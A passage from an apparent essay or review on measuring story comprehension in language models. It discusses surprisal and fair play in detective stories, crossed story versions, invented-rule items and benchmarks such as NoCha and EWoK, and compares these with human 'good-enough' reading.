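A detective story aims for an ending that is unexpected but coherent. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories with Language Models*, show that no single reader can find such an ending both fully surprising and fully prepared for. Their argument compares an ordinary reader with a brilliant detective who draws everything from the clues that they allow. If there are *n* suspects and the reader starts with no opinion, then after *i* paragraphs

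$$H_i=\log_2 n-C_i+G_i$$

*Hᵢ* is the reader's average surprisal, in bits, on learning who did it. *Cᵢ* is the information that the clues have given the brilliant detective, and it measures the story's coherence. *Gᵢ* is how much of that information the reader has missed or misread.

With four suspects, log₂ *n* is 2 bits. If the clues have given the detective 1.5 bits, an equally clever reader has only 0.5 bits of surprise left. A reader who gives the culprit a probability of one in eight is surprised by 3 bits, so their *Gᵢ* is 2.5 bits. This reader has been misled, and is now further from the truth than someone who hasn't read the story, who would be surprised by 2 bits.

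The formula describes an average over all the stories a writer or model might produce, so any one story could still contain a lucky surprise. It also assumes that the genre's clues are honest, so that the detective's reasoning is close to the best possible prediction. Within those limits, it explains how a good twist can fool readers until the ending, yet let them see in hindsight how the clues led to it.

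A test that measures surprisal once, from left to right, captures only the gullible reading, which takes the story at face value. Wagner and colleagues therefore add a backward test. They hide an earlier paragraph, show a model the solution, and have it pick the hidden paragraph from several alternatives. If the solution explains the clues, it should make the hidden paragraph easier to identify.

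In stories by nine models from 2024, the solution generally helped less than the paragraphs that followed the hidden one. This is partly because nearby paragraphs often continue the same conversation, but the result also suggests that the endings did little to explain the clues. The researchers also calculate a fair-play score, which should equal a coherence score minus the average probability that a gullible reader gives the true culprit. The published averages don't fit this definition. GPT-4o's two components, 0.61 and 0.59, differ by 0.02, but its fair-play score is 0.20, so the ranking of models deserves little weight.

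Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, cut 30 amateur mystery stories just before the revelation and collected four endings for each: the author's, two by GPT-4o and one by a small model, Phi-3. Four students rated every ending on six criteria and chose the most surprising ending for each story. The last column shows how a rating one point higher on a five-point scale changed the odds that an ending was chosen.

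| Criterion | What a high rating means | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Initiatory | reveals an earlier event that caused the mystery | +42% |
| Post-dictable | explains everything in retrospect, without contradictions | +33% |
| Important | matters to the main character | +30%, not reliable |
| Immutability violation | contradicts a fixed fact of the story's world | +5%, not reliable |
| Valence | turns out well for the main character | −23% |
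| Predictable | a typical reader could have seen it coming | −39% |

(The paper's text puts the last figure at 60%, but its own coefficient gives 39%.)

Predictability and post-dictability are close to the two dimensions of the test with Mary's orders, so ratings like these could help sort real endings into its four cells. The students favoured endings that made sense afterwards even though they were asked to choose the most surprising ending, not the best one, so what readers call surprising depends on more than low probability.

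The author's ending received 58 of the 120 votes, GPT-4o's two endings received 58 together, and Phi-3's received 4. In one story, a British agent has been following a Soviet spy who wears a red scarf. He learns that she has been murdered, and then sees a red scarf in a colleague's car. In the author's ending, the colleague is working for the Soviets and killed her because she had defected. In one of GPT-4o's endings, she is alive, and she and the agent have apparently known each other all along. Both endings are unexpected, but only the author's explains the scarf in the car.

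### Invented rules

General knowledge can still help with all of these items, because everybody knows what vegetarians eat. Stories with invented rules remove this help. In one story, the custom in the town of Marrowby is that whoever sits down first pays for the meal, and a second version changes "first" to "last". Mary takes a table and her brother joins her ten minutes later. The two possible endings have either Mary or her brother reach for a wallet when the bill comes, and knowledge about restaurants doesn't reveal which is right.

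New books serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. In one NoCha pair, about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, the true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. The false claim is that her skills let her work it out. Skilled people usually succeed at such things, but in the novel the "key" is really a cure for a poison and opens nothing.

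Karpinska and colleagues found that models did substantially worse on speculative fiction with a lot of world-building, though such novels may also be longer or prompt harder claims. Models scored 59.8% on pairs of claims that readers could settle from one or two sentences and 41.6% on pairs that required the whole book. On about 350 pairs, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the full text and 51.0% with only 50 excerpts, which a search program chose because they shared words with the claim. Much of its success may therefore have come from finding the right passage, with less need to follow the whole plot. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

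A new story stops being new to a model once the model has trained on it. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of their claims private, and Ivanova and colleagues put theirs behind passwords, so that developers don't train on them by accident. An invented rule also tests a narrower skill than most fiction requires. A model could work out who pays in Marrowby and still misjudge whether Mary's brother would be offended.

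### Comparing probabilities, continuations and judgements

The last step is to measure the same model in more than one way. Ivanova and colleagues compared word probabilities with the answers models gave when asked to rate plausibility from 1 to 5 or to choose between two contexts. Probabilities nearly always gave better results. The best model, a version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80% by probability, while people scored 95%.

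Many models gave the same rating to everything, which still earned them 50% because a tie scored half a point. When ties earned nothing, the best rating score, from Llama 3 70B, fell to 59%, and that of a smaller model, MPT-7B, fell to 2%. Judged by its ratings alone, MPT-7B would seem to have learned nothing about the subject, but its score based on probabilities was well above chance.

The models that judged claims about novels often gave inaccurate explanations even when they had labelled the claim correctly. The explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, or the answer may have been a lucky guess.

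Free continuation is closest to what writers use models for, and the hardest to score. After the plane crash that kills Kimmy, the fine-tuned models wrote that she went shopping in Paris. Liu and colleagues report that an Olmo model without that fine-tuning wrote only an explanation that nobody was left alive to be excited about museums, so there could be no new ending. This response got full marks for avoiding contradictions and the lowest mark for completeness. A test that counted only contradictions would have ranked it as highly as a good ending.

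Crossing the stories also makes free continuations easier to interpret. The designer can sample 50 continuations of each version and count how often Mary orders meat. If she orders it in 10% of continuations when she is a vegetarian and 60% when she is not, the story has clearly influenced the model, but the model still contradicts the vegetarian version one time in ten.

None of the existing tests discussed here combines all of these steps.

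| Test | Same ending in two contexts | Same words in both contexts | Typical answer wrong by design | New or invented material | Credit only for whole pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced COPA | in training only | no | no | no | no |
| Shuffled stories (Beyer and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| EWoK (Ivanova and colleagues) | yes | in some items | no | no | half credit for one match |
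| NoCha | no | one book only | in some items | yes | yes |
| Nested sentences (Madhusudan and colleagues) | no | no | yes | no | no |

EWoK also scored its items with word vectors. Their accuracy was only 39%, below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because word vectors can't distinguish contexts that contain the same words in a different order. Yet language models, unlike people, tended to do better on the topics where word vectors did better. Word overlap may therefore affect the results even in a carefully crossed test.

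### What passing would show

On a behavioural view, a model that passed a test with all of these features would have understood the stories, because understanding a story means being able to do what a good reader does with it. A teacher can find out whether a pupil has followed a novel by asking about the plot, without examining the pupil's brain.

A system can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test of that length without working anything out.

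Defenders of the behavioural view can answer that behaviour also exposed Hans. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know, it failed. Block's machine would have to store far more possible conversations than any real device could hold. Crossed stories create the same problem for shortcuts. A story with 20 independent details, each with two possible values, has about a million versions. A rule that gave the right ending for all of them would have to track the 20 details, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a situation model.

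On a second view, a model follows the story only if it builds a representation of who is in the story and what has happened, and uses it to choose the next sentence. The practical argument for this view is that it helps predict how the model will do on untested stories. A model that uses a representation of Mary's diet should also get her breakfast right, while a model with a rule about dinners that happens to work may not.

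This view needs stronger evidence from inside the model than probes or the ablations by Liu and colleagues provide. One way to get it is to edit the model's representation of Mary so that it marks her as a meat-eater, then check whether her order changes while everything else stays the same. In a similar experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues altered their Othello model's internal record of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match.

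Nobody has settled what the right process is, which weakens the internal view. A model might represent a story quite differently from a person and still use it reliably. If the standard is the process in human readers, how carefully people read also matters.

### How deeply people read

People take shortcuts too. In the Moses illusion, which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981, people fail to notice that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah. The substitution works because Moses and Noah have a lot in common, so the error looks like a case of matching related words.

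Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues use the term "good-enough" processing for readers' more general habit of settling for an interpretation that will do for the moment, even if the sentence doesn't support it. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", many people say that Anna dressed the baby, although the sentence grammatically means that she dressed herself.

In 1992, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff made a related proposal about whole texts. They argued that readers without a special goal automatically make only those inferences that connect neighbouring sentences or rest on information that comes to mind quickly and easily. On this account, people don't routinely build the full situation model that the internal view seems to require.

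These findings make it unreasonable to say that a model has no understanding just because it sometimes relies on a shortcut, but they don't show that people have only shortcuts. Someone who misses the error in the Moses question can usually correct it when asked who built the ark. How deeply people read also depends on their purpose. Benjamin Swets and colleagues found in 2008 that readers spent longer on ambiguous sentences when they expected questions about them. McKoon and Ratcliff's proposal also has to account for the finding that readers slow down when Mary orders the cheeseburger, even after several sentences about something else. It can if her diet comes to mind easily when food is mentioned, so part of the dispute is about how much of a story readers can easily recall.

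Models can be defended in the same way, since a reminder helped GPT-5.4 find errors about what characters could know. A fair comparison has to give people and models the same items and instructions, as Ivanova and colleagues did with their ratings. Madhusudan and colleagues tested their nested sentences on people and found that plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others. But they had only 24 participants, with three for each sentence, too few to show whether people rely on plausibility less than models do.

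A larger study could give people and models the same crossed stories twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing time to reread and check. People would probably make many of the models' mistakes when hurried. If people switched to the soup after checking but a model kept choosing the cheeseburger, carelessness would no longer explain the difference.
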